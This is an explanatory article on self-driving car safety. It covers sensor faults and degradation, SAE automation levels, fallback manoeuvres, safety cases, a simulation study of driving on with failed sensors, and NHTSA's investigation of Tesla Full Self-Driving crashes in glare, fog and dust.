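# Safety of self-driving cars: failed sensors, justified rule-breaking and the case for keeping a driver on watch

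## How a self-driving car senses, decides and falls back

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software take over driving work such as steering, braking, accelerating and watching the traffic. The name covers two very different products. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving, a system that steers and brakes through city streets while the owner has to keep watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering document behind most of the field's vocabulary, advises against the word "self-driving" because people use it both for cars with no driver and for cars that still need one. SAE calls hardware and software that can do the whole driving task an automated driving system, or ADS.

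Driverless taxis have moved past the pilot stage, and the public can ride in them in ten US cities, according to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). Motional, a Boston robotaxi developer backed by the carmaker Hyundai, was still running its own passenger service on the Las Vegas Strip under supervision when it published the report, and planned to start driverless service later in the year. The report's description of Motional's car is a fair guide to how such cars work in general.

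### From the sensor to the brake

Motional's car has three main kinds of sensor that might detect a pedestrian stepping into the road from beside a parked lorry, and each measures something different.

A camera records the light a person reflects in colour and fine detail. Of the three sensors, it is the best at telling a person from a post or a red signal from a green one, but a single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance, and the change in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the person is approaching or receding. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses in the same way and builds a cloud of points that traces the person's shape in three dimensions.

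The software then merges these streams into one three-dimensional model of the surroundings and labels the vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and traffic signals in it. Satellite positioning and motion sensors help locate the car on a stored map of lanes and crossings. The system continuously tracks the pedestrian and predicts whether she will continue across the lane or stop at its edge. The planning software needs this prediction to choose the car's path and speed. If the plan is to stop, a drive-by-wire interface carries the command to the brakes as an electrical signal.

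A mistake early in this chain affects every later step. If the detection software misses the pedestrian, the prediction software can't predict their path and the planner treats the lane as empty. Motional therefore runs automatic emergency braking alongside the main system, with its own sensing and control hardware, to guard against hitting something ahead.

### What blinds each sensor

Low sun and oncoming headlights dazzle a camera, darkness leaves it with too little light, and dirt on the lens blocks part of its view. Fog, heavy rain and dust scatter lidar's laser light, which weakens the echoes from real objects and can add false echoes from the droplets or dust. Radar's longer waves get through fog and dust much better but produce a coarse image, so radar is better at detecting objects than at identifying them.

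Sensors also have weaknesses unrelated to the weather. In Fierce Sensors' *Q&A*, a 2026 interview, Taylor Gage, an engineer at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, said that radar and lidar processing gives priority to strong echoes, so it may filter out the faint echo from a person standing next to a lorry. Radar can also detect someone on a skateboard but discard the reading as false, because a human-sized object is moving faster than any human runs. Some towns paint crosswalks to look like concrete columns standing in the road, and the illusion fools cameras as well as drivers.

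Gage proposes making the sensors check one another. If the camera reports columns and the radar reports a clear road, the car can conclude that the camera is wrong and carry on. That is correct for painted columns but would be disastrous for the skateboarder, whom the camera detects and the radar misses. Because a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, designers also have to know what each type is bad at. Adding more sensors helps less if the same fog or glare blinds them all.

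### Broken sensors and blinded ones

Engineers distinguish sensor faults from sensor degradation. A sensor has a fault if it is broken, disconnected, misaligned or reporting wrong values, as when a camera's cable is severed. A sensor is degraded if it is intact but detects too little because of fog, dust, rain, dirt or glare, as when a camera points at the setting sun.

A severed cable is easy to detect because the signal stops. A dazzled camera, however, keeps delivering images on time and can pass every electrical check, so the software has to detect from the content of the images that something is missing.

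Each problem has its own safety standard. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means keeping a malfunction in a part or program from hurting anyone. ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (SOTIF), covers parts that work as their makers intended but are still not good enough for the situation. Gage thinks the problems covered by this second standard are what really hold driverless cars back, and that duplicate hardware alone will not solve them. He works for a company that sells radar chips, so he has an interest in recommending a variety of sensors, but his point about duplicates holds regardless. A spare camera can take over when a cable is severed, but glare from the sun is likely to blind both cameras.

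Companies do not always distinguish degraded sensing from a fault. Motional counts degraded sensing as a kind of fault and responds to both in the same way. Monitors compare the state of safety-critical parts with set thresholds, raise a fault code when a reading is too far out of range, and stop the car if necessary. SAE International makes a firmer distinction for systems that a driver supervises. Its definition of a system failure excludes brief lapses caused by the system's design limits. So a system that briefly loses the lane markings in glare has not failed in SAE's sense, and the driver is expected to watch for such lapses.

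### Who must notice, and who must act

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself everywhere a competent person could drive). The three levels that matter most for safety arguments are easiest to tell apart by who must notice a problem and who must then act.

| Level | Who must notice | Who must act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver | Tesla's Full Self-Driving with its owner supervising |
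| 3 | The system, except for obvious breakdowns such as a burst tyre | The person in the driver's seat, usually after an alert | A feature that drives in motorway traffic jams |
| 4 | The system | The system | A Waymo taxi |

SAE uses "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed, though most people use the term for Level 2, where the system does both. A Level 2 system can still miss things on the road, so the driver has to watch continuously and correct it without waiting for a warning. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE document, gives the rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

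At Level 3 the person may look away but has to respond to a takeover request (SAE calls it a "request to intervene"), an alert that tells them to resume control. For example, if a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it sounds the alert, and the person takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage. SAE compares this readiness to being able to hear a fire alarm without watching it. A Level 3 system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. Whether that is long enough for somebody absorbed in an email depends on how people react, but SAE defines Level 3 on the assumption that it is.

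At Level 4, everyone in the car is a passenger and may sleep. The system must handle its own failures, but only under the conditions it was designed for.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the system to do, and SAE says that no set of tests could establish it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is therefore still formally responsible for acting, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. The levels define who is responsible for what, so a car can have any of them even when the person or the software fails to do the job.

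### Where a car may drive, and how it gives up

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times of day its makers designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It reaches the edge of its domain at dusk. Some limits are less sharp. A motorway system that needs visible lane lines may cross a short worn patch by relying on its map or following the car in front, but if the lines stay hidden for longer, it has to hand over control or stop.

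When a self-driving car cannot safely continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. The driving that takes it there is the fallback manoeuvre (or minimal risk manoeuvre). For example, a robotaxi that suffers a serious failure in city traffic might perform a fallback manoeuvre by switching on its hazard lights, steering to the side and braking. It reaches the minimal risk condition once it has stopped on the shoulder with its lights flashing. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a British definition, lists other reasons for giving up a trip, including a mechanical breakdown and a driver who ignores a takeover request.

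The term "minimal risk condition" sounds more reassuring than it should, because it can include a stop in the car's own lane. A stop on a wide shoulder is the easy case, but the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) asked whether a stop in a live traffic lane qualifies at all. SAE International allows a stop within the car's current path. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for interpreting new United Nations rules, those rules set when a car must reach the condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car could stop in its lane or find the nearest parking spot, which makes a big difference to the driver behind or to a fire engine trying to get past.

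A driverless car that has stopped, or is about to, can also request remote assistance, in which people elsewhere answer the car's questions or suggest a path without steering it directly. For example, a taxi might halt because the object in its lane looks too big to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, makes the same distinction in its advice to operators, with the person giving guidance and the automated system keeping control of the vehicle. SAE uses a separate term, remote driving, for braking or steering from a distance.

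### Arguing that a car is safe

Developers cannot test every situation that a car will meet, so they write a safety case. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, define it as an argument, backed by convincing evidence, that a given system meets its safety goals in a given environment. In one small part of the case, for example, a developer might claim that the car can still stop safely after losing a camera, argue that the neighbouring sensors cover the same area, and give the results of trials with the camera unplugged as evidence. The main claim in Motional's safety case is that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Claims about how the company runs itself, how the car tolerates failures and how well it drives support the main one. Part of the evidence comes from simulation, in which every major software release goes through the equivalent of 15 years of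 driving.

UL 4600 is the standard for writing a self-driving car's safety case. UL asks for a structured set of claims, argument and evidence that is reasonably complete and well formed. The case has to cover the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety, including any support the car relies on. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported its publication on 1 April 2020 and noted that the 281-page standard does not prescribe a technology or a test for the car to pass. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that the industry wanted more than ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because those two standards alone do not go far enough for Levels 3 to 5.

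The scope of UL 4600's third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. A Level 2 car does not meet that assumption because its safety depends on an attentive driver.

The company that builds a self-driving car usually also makes the argument that it is safe, so somebody has to judge that argument. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, found that systematic ways of doing so remain underdeveloped and proposed his own method. The gap matters more now that regulators rely on safety cases. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules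 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also submit their safety management to audit, record safety data and keep monitoring the cars once they are on the road.

### When a defect reaches the road

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can open a preliminary evaluation when complaints or other data suggest a defect. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of eight months for completing one. If the concern persists, the agency can begin an engineering analysis, a detailed technical study with a target of 18 months. A recall is the formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect. According to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, the manufacturer can begin one itself or NHTSA can order it. The remedy is free and, for an automated car, is often a software update.

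### Three open questions

When a self-driving car's sensing fails, it might stop at once, look for a better place to stop, or drive on with the sensors it has left, and each choice can injure someone.

It also does not settle when a car should break a traffic rule. According to UN News, the new UN regulation requires self-driving cars to comply with traffic rules and to drive at least as well as a competent human. These requirements can conflict, since competent human drivers cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree.

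Level 2 depends on a person noticing the system's rare mistakes after many miles without one, which raises the question of whether a watching driver helps.

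## Driving on with failed sensors: a 2026 simulation study

A car that loses some of its sensors at motorway speed may cause a rear-end collision if it brakes hard without knowing what is behind it. In *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System*, Tang, Yang and Nishimura (2026) describe software they tested in simulation at Keio University in Japan. The software takes over once the automated driving system abandons its trip. It uses the sensors that still work to select whether to brake, hold speed or head for the shoulder.

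### Choosing a manoeuvre with the remaining sensors

The simulated car has a lidar that covers every direction out to 200 metres, eight radars and four cameras. Tang and colleagues listed what the car needs to know during a fallback manoeuvre: where the lane markings are, whether the shoulder is usable, and how far away and how fast the nearby vehicles are. They then worked out which failures would leave the car without each piece of information.

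Only the two forward cameras can detect lane markings. If both fail, the software blocks lane changes and lane following, so the car can only slow down in a straight line. Without the right-hand camera, the car cannot determine whether the shoulder is suitable for stopping, so it stays off it.

Lidar and radar both measure the distance and speed of other vehicles. If one of them fails, the software relies on the other and assumes the worst about its accuracy, for example by treating a vehicle as up to 3 metres closer than the long-range radar indicates. If both sensors covering the same direction fail, the car has a blind area, and the software puts an imaginary vehicle in it. An imaginary vehicle ahead stands still where the sensors last detected a real one, or 200 metres away if they had detected none. One behind travels at the speed limit, and one alongside keeps pace with the car. *Contingency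 Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, describes other planners that also treat blind spots as occupied.

The software then calculates two safety margins. Time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, and should be at least 5 seconds. Time headway is the gap ahead divided by the car's own speed, and should be at least 2 seconds. In ordinary cases, if every margin is adequate, the car brakes gently at 2 m/s². If the vehicle ahead is too close, it brakes at 4 m/s². If only the vehicle behind is too close, the car holds its speed.

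The software calculates the braking needed for an imaginary vehicle ahead as v²/(2D), where v is the car's speed and D is the remaining distance minus a 10% margin. It keeps the result between 2 and 6 m/s². If the car needs less than 4 m/s² and a vehicle is closing in from behind, the software can postpone braking. Otherwise the car brakes despite any risk from behind.

### Three motorway scenarios

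In scenario A, the lidar and two forward-facing radars fail while the car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The last vehicle detected ahead was 100 metres away, so the software assumes that a stationary vehicle is there. Another car is 50 metres behind, travelling at 27 m/s. The simulated car brakes, easing off three times because the car behind is getting too close, and stops 1.3 metres short of the assumed vehicle. The true margin would be slightly smaller, because the simulation counts the car as stopped once it has slowed to 2 m/s, and braking from there at 4 m/s² would take another half a metre.

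Scenario B disables the lidar and two rear-facing radars. The car is travelling at 22 m/s, with a slightly slower vehicle 80 metres ahead and a much faster one, at 30 m/s, 50 metres behind. The car cannot detect the faster vehicle, so it acts as if something is there and holds its speed for the first 2.6 seconds while an external display warns the traffic behind. It then brakes in stages and stops without a collision. In Tang and colleagues' simple baseline, which brakes at a constant 4 m/s² from the start, the car was hit from behind after 2.75 seconds.

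In scenario C the lidar and the left-hand radars fail, but the car can still check its right side, where it needs to go. It starts in the middle of three lanes, slows down behind the vehicle ahead and waits for a safe gap. It changes lanes after 7.5 seconds, moves onto the shoulder after 12.1 seconds and stops there.

Scenario B is the best evidence for the strategy, but the baseline was easy to beat because it ignored the traffic behind. The result also depends on the simulation's assumption that the other driver brakes 2 seconds after the display lights up. If that driver did not brake, the 8 m/s difference in speed would close the 50-metre gap in just over six seconds.

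Tang and colleagues did not run the baseline in scenarios A and C, so it is unknown whether their rules work better than plain braking there. Scenario A is more worrying because the car brakes for a vehicle that may not exist and risks being hit by the car behind. The researchers acknowledge that the danger grows if the car behind is closer or faster, or if its driver is slower to react.

The larger limitation is that the software did not have to work out which sensors had failed, because the simulation supplied that information. The simulation also supplied the positions of the other vehicles directly, so the software had no camera images or laser echoes to interpret. Every failure was total. The study therefore tests decision rules under the assumptions that the car has already found the fault and that its remaining sensors work to specification, both of which are hard to meet on a real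 road.

### How a car finds a fault

The simplest check is a self-test, in which a sensor checks its own voltage, temperature or memory and reports anything out of range. The car's computer can also check for missing or late data. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes automated shuttles that check whether and how often the lidar's data packets arrive, and how long messages take to get through. When the lidar fails, the software that locates the shuttle soon fails too, so the diagnosis system ignores errors in anything that depends on a sensor it has already flagged as faulty.

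These checks miss a sensor that delivers wrong data on time. Another test compares each reading with predicted motion. A car travelling at 20 m/s should get 2 metres closer to a parked lorry every tenth of a second, so a reading that puts the lorry 10 metres closer is suspect. Readings are also suspect if the lorry vanishes for one frame and then comes back.

The car can also compare its sensors with each other, although a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. If the camera software reports a cyclist and the lidar software reports an empty lane, the camera software may have mistaken a shadow for a cyclist, or the lidar may have missed a real one. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection, which is noticing that something is wrong, from fault identification, which is working out which part is wrong.

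Identifying the faulty sensor takes more evidence. If the camera and radar both report an object that the lidar does not, a single lidar fault would explain the disagreement, whereas a camera fault would explain it only if the radar were wrong too. One of the methods Antonante and colleagues developed looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the test results. They tried their monitors in a simulator on Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software. The monitors typically ran in under 5 milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, gave the car enough warning to stop before an accident.

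The explanation that assumes the fewest faults can be wrong. If fog makes the camera and the lidar miss the same cyclist, the radar's correct reading is rejected because the other two sensors agree. In a worked example in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), the checks could identify the faulty component only if there was just one. Cars that rely on cameras alone, as Tesla's do, cannot compare readings across sensor types.

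Merging sensor data can make it harder to tell which sensor has failed. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out that software which gives less weight to poor data can hide a fault without identifying the sensor responsible. That may be enough for the next second of driving, but applying the Keio rules requires knowing which sensor has failed. Possenti and colleagues also published 94 software routines that add artificial faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, so that developers can test their detection methods on known faults.

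Misalignment is one of the harder faults to find because each sensor still works properly. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a camera and a lidar that are 1 degree out of line with each other. At 100 metres, their readings for the same object are 1.75 metres apart, about half the width of a lane. The software may then match a pedestrian in the image with laser echoes from something else and report the wrong position with high confidence.

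### Why a second sensor may add less than it seems

The argument for backup sensors is that independent systems rarely fail at the same time. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) proposed giving a car two complete sensing systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Weast calculated that if each system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. He worked for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, a maker of camera systems for cars.

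The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. In an invented example, two sensors each miss an object once in 1,000 times. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or once in a million. If instead 5% of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy rain, that makes both miss at once, those shared misses alone occur 0.05 × 0.001 of the time, or 5 times in 100,000. The remaining independent misses coincide less than once in a million times and hardly change the total. The pair therefore fails about 50 times as often as multiplying the two miss rates predicts.

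The same invented 5% would change Weast's figure even more. His two systems would fail together about once in 200,000 hours, 500 times as often as he calculated. Once there is a shared cause of failure, making each sensor better in clear weather hardly helps. The designer has to reduce the shared cause or add a sensor that it does not affect.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's own case for the multiplication, argues that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but in different ways. The camera tends to miss real objects, while the lidar tends to report objects that are not there. If so, bad weather would rarely make both miss the same pedestrian. But a lidar in fog can miss real objects too.

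Systems that use different data can also make the same mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined neural networks that viewed the same three-dimensional digits from different directions, and concluded that designers cannot assume the networks' errors are independent. Recognising digits is very different from perceiving traffic, so the result does not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Still, it puts the burden on anyone who multiplies the sensors' failure rates to show that the failures are independent.

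### What happens when researchers switch sensors off

Recent experiments have tested the Keio study's other assumption, that the remaining sensors keep working as before. Most use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. They score detection software by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the software finds real objects in the right place without reporting false ones. Both experiments in the table tested BEVFusion, a program that combines camera images and lidar points in a single overhead view.

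| Experiment | All sensors working | Cameras impaired | Lidar impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, BEVFusion | 68.5 | 65.7 (dirty lenses) | 50.1 (90% of points removed) |
| Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.2 (all cameras off) | 0.0 (lidar off) |
| Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion with their fix | 68.3 | 63.6 (all cameras off) | 32.8 (lidar off) |

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, blurred parts of the images to imitate dirty lenses and deleted lidar points at random to imitate fog or rain. Dirty lenses made little difference as long as the lidar worked. When the system used lidar alone, deleting 90% of the points cut its detection score from 64.7 to 34.1, and detection of distant objects worsened most. That counts against Mobileye's argument, since a lidar in this state misses real objects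 just as a camera does. Random deletion is only a rough imitation of fog, which removes distant echoes first.

The zero in the table comes from *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026). With the lidar off, the cameras still delivered good images, but the program detected almost nothing. It had learned to rely so heavily on lidar that it could not use the images alone. A list of working sensors would have shown every camera as available, and a car following the Keio rules would have kept relying on them.

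Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a second path through the software that interprets the images without help from the lidar, and by hiding one type of sensor during part of the training. The score without lidar rose to 32.8, almost the same as the 32.6 that a camera-only detector achieved in their tests. The fix therefore restores camera-only performance but cannot replace the lidar. It also helps little when the same conditions affect both sensors. In the heaviest simulated snow, which corrupted both the images and the lidar data, it raised the score only from 0.5 to 2.5.

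*MambaFusion* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in another detector trained with missing sensors, which kept 85.2% of its normal mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. The paper says this performance preserves essential safety margins, but a detection score cannot establish that. The score treats each moment separately, so it does not distinguish a pedestrian missed for a tenth of a second from one missed until impact.

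### How fast a car can go when it sees less

Shorter sight calls for a lower speed, and the limit follows from the distance a car needs to stop. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance of v·t before its brakes act, where t is the delay, and then v²/(2a) while it brakes at a rate of a. To stop for a stationary object that appears at the edge of its sensing range R, it must satisfy:

v²/(2a) + v·t ≤ R

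Solving for the highest permissible speed gives:

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − a·t

With a range of 100 metres, braking of 3 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the limit is about 23 m/s, or 83 km/h. The car covers 11.5 metres before the brakes act and another 88.5 metres while braking. If the range falls to 50 metres, the limit is about 16 m/s, or 57 km/h. Halving the range lowers the limit by less than a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

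Tang and colleagues use the same braking term for imaginary vehicles. In their scenario A, the car was travelling at 25 m/s, slightly over the limit in this example, with an assumed obstacle 100 metres ahead, so it had to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stop in time.

The formula's accuracy depends on its value for R. A lidar may detect a lorry at 100 metres but a dark-clothed pedestrian only at 40, and the safe speed depends on the shorter distance. An oncoming vehicle also covers part of the distance, and a wet road weakens braking.

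### Slow down, pull over or stop

Driving on at reduced speed relies most heavily on the remaining sensors, because the car still has to follow its lane and react to traffic, and a second failure could leave it with none. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that a car may need different capabilities after a fault depending on whether it must keep driving or only reach a stop. A slow car is also a hazard on a fast road, so the Keio software lets the car hold a low speed for at most 200 metres while it waits for a gap. That is the distance its sensors could reliably cover before the failure.

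Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car has to move sideways into space that it must be able to check. A mistake can injure somebody, as in 2023, when a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian while pulling over. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The shoulder may not be a safe place to stay, either. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes cases in which the traffic around a stopped car changes and a remote operator has to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at unacceptable risk.

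Stopping in the lane needs the least sensing. The *Contingency Planning* review cites a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors. The main danger is being hit from behind. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that this kind of fallback assumes other traffic can adapt to a stationary car. In fog, the drivers behind can't see far either. A driver doing 25 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 metres to stop, which may be further than they can see.

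Under ISO 23793-1, an international standard for these manoeuvres, stopping on the shoulder is generally preferable to stopping in the lane, according to Tang and colleagues. That is sensible if the car can still check the shoulder and the lanes it must cross. If it cannot, a controlled stop in its own lane is probably less risky, and driving on is justified only until the car can reach a safer place to stop. None of these studies has crash data to show how often each choice would be right.

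### A monitor that hands over to a person

Some designs bring in a human once the car has stopped. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) describe an onboard monitor they built for a driverless parcel van at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany. It runs alongside the driving software and makes two checks. The first counts the lidar points inside a safety zone around the van, and too many points mean an obstacle. The second measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops if leaves cover the lens or the light is too poor.

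If either check fails, the monitor triggers an emergency stop and alerts an operator in a control centre, who takes over responsibility for the van. The operator looks at the live sensor data and decides what to do. If a bin is partly blocking a narrow road, they can let the van continue with a smaller safety distance while they watch, or drive it remotely. If leaves are covering the camera, they have to ask someone nearby, such as the postman, to remove them. The van returns to full automation only when the operator agrees.

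The best feature of this design is that the van begins to stop without waiting for a person, so a slow operator causes a delay instead of a crash. *A Sensor-Centric Survey* describes a similar precaution in production cars, which typically run the monitor and the fallback controller on a separate processor that keeps working if the main perception software stalls.

Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the system on a one-eighth-scale model and then on a full-sized vehicle at a test track in Brunswick. The monitor detected a translucent bag over the camera and requested a stop. In the obstacle test, they drove the vehicle towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s, and the monitor requested an emergency stop 1 metre before impact. Taken literally, that is too late, because a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 2 metres to stop from 5 m/s and about 33 metres from 20 m/s.

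The evaluation was qualitative and did not count missed faults or false alarms. If the lidar stops sending data, the lidar check finds no points in the safety zone, so the monitor will treat the road as clear unless another check catches the failure. The team used formal verification, a mathematical check of every state the software can reach, to show that the handover logic keeps the van safe. This guarantee assumes negligible delay within the van and on its link to the control centre.

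## Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

If glare or fog spoils the camera images, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on the driver to take over while the car is still moving, whereas the parcel van at Clausthal begins to stop before anyone in the control centre has to act. FSD's software should detect the problem and warn the driver, but since October 2024 NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which the warning came too late or not at all.

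### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the investigation (PE24031) after four reports of Teslas that crashed with FSD engaged in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars, a 2021 Model Y, killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. That crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, according to a Reuters report relayed by Newser. The other three cars were Model 3s, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, and one of those crashes led to a reported injury.

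This first stage, the preliminary evaluation, took 17 months, about twice NHTSA's target. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage, reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. It also lists six more recent incidents that NHTSA planned to examine.

The number of cars under investigation rose at the same time, from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, because the second stage added two model years. Both stages cover the Model S, X, 3 and Y and the Cybertruck, but the first stopped at model year 2024 and the second runs to 2026. The total counts every car that might have the defect, whether or not it has crashed.

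In 2024 investigators asked whether FSD could "detect and respond appropriately" to poor visibility (Fortune, 2024). NHTSA now alleges a narrower defect, that FSD fails to detect when its own sensing has deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately. Tesla could fix a defect defined this way with better warnings, even if the cameras still could not cope with fog.

### Why an attentive driver might need a warning

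Teslas used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system for the car's sensors, and used a software update to add it to new cars and ones already on the road.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), its 2 July letter to Tesla, limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car cannot clear on its own. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition because wipers and headlights can handle them. A camera can cope with some bright light by changing its exposure. Dust hanging over a road is different because nothing on the car can remove it.

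FSD is a Level 2 system, so its driver has to watch the road. She can see fog but can't tell how well the cameras are working in it. FSD may have driven her safely through thicker fog the day before. Low sun may dazzle the camera behind the windscreen while a visor shades her eyes. NHTSA inferred from the circumstances of the nine crashes that the drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

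### The seconds before a crash

A warning can prevent a crash only if four things happen in time. The software has to recognise that visibility is poor, decide whether to keep driving, and alert the driver, and the driver then has to react. NHTSA asked Tesla how long the software's part takes, broken into these intervals:

- from the moment the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the software recognises it
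- from recognition until the decision to stay engaged or hand over
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until FSD disengages

A hypothetical example shows how little time the software has to warn the driver. A Tesla is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a cloud of dust that hides a stationary lorry, and the dust comes into view when the lorry is 150 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 metres to stop. That leaves 60 metres, or 2.4 seconds, for the software to recognise the dust, decide what to do and sound the alert. If the driver has been relying on the car and takes 3 seconds to react, the software has only 0.9 seconds.

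The car could also gain time by slowing down as soon as it detects haze. At 15 m/s, the quicker driver would need only about 41 metres to stop. NHTSA therefore asked what braking, slowing or steering FSD performs before it hands control to the driver.

According to the published findings, in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to reach the brake cannot brake in time if the alert comes one second before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

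The failures to detect the vehicle and the haze may have the same cause. The software for detecting vehicles and the software for judging visibility both depend on the cameras, and a lorry hidden by pale dust can look like an empty road in the image. Detecting the haze is still possible in principle. The Clausthal monitor did something similar by measuring the sharpness of its camera images, but it was detecting a bag over the lens, which is easier than detecting dust 100 metres away.

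NHTSA's summaries do not describe what the drivers were doing or how they responded to any alert they received. The agency has asked for the number and type of visibility alerts before each crash, the time between the last alert and the impact, and the speed at impact. Without those figures, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell how many of the nine crashes an attentive driver could have avoided.

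### An update that might have affected three crashes

Tesla reported the Arizona death to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. Tesla later reviewed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of them if it had been installed.

That claim is modest, because an update can affect a crash by producing an earlier alert that the driver still misses. Tesla's analysis also implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, almost 21 months after Tesla started work on the update, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. NHTSA's concern covers both the original and the updated system.

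There may be more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying every crash with FSD engaged, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) refers to numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection and said that it had fixed it. Some severe crashes may leave no automatic record because, as Senator Markey's office pointed out in June 2026, a crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data to Tesla.

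Tesla calls its second remedy direct photon counting. A camera normally turns the raw light readings from its sensor into a finished picture, which can wash out detail near the sun. Photon counting gives the driving software the raw readings instead. On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said the technique eliminated the degradation that glare causes.

Raw readings could well help with glare, as long as the light does not overwhelm the sensor. They can help much less with fog and dust, which scatter the light from a lorry before it reaches the lens. NHTSA asked Tesla for its test results and for the hardware and software versions that have photon counting. It also asked Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved FSD's response in each crash.

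### False alarms and missed warnings

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This makes the alert easier to miss, since a driver looking at the road can hear a chime but may not notice a yellow message on a screen. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers. The change cannot explain the Arizona death, which happened in 2023.

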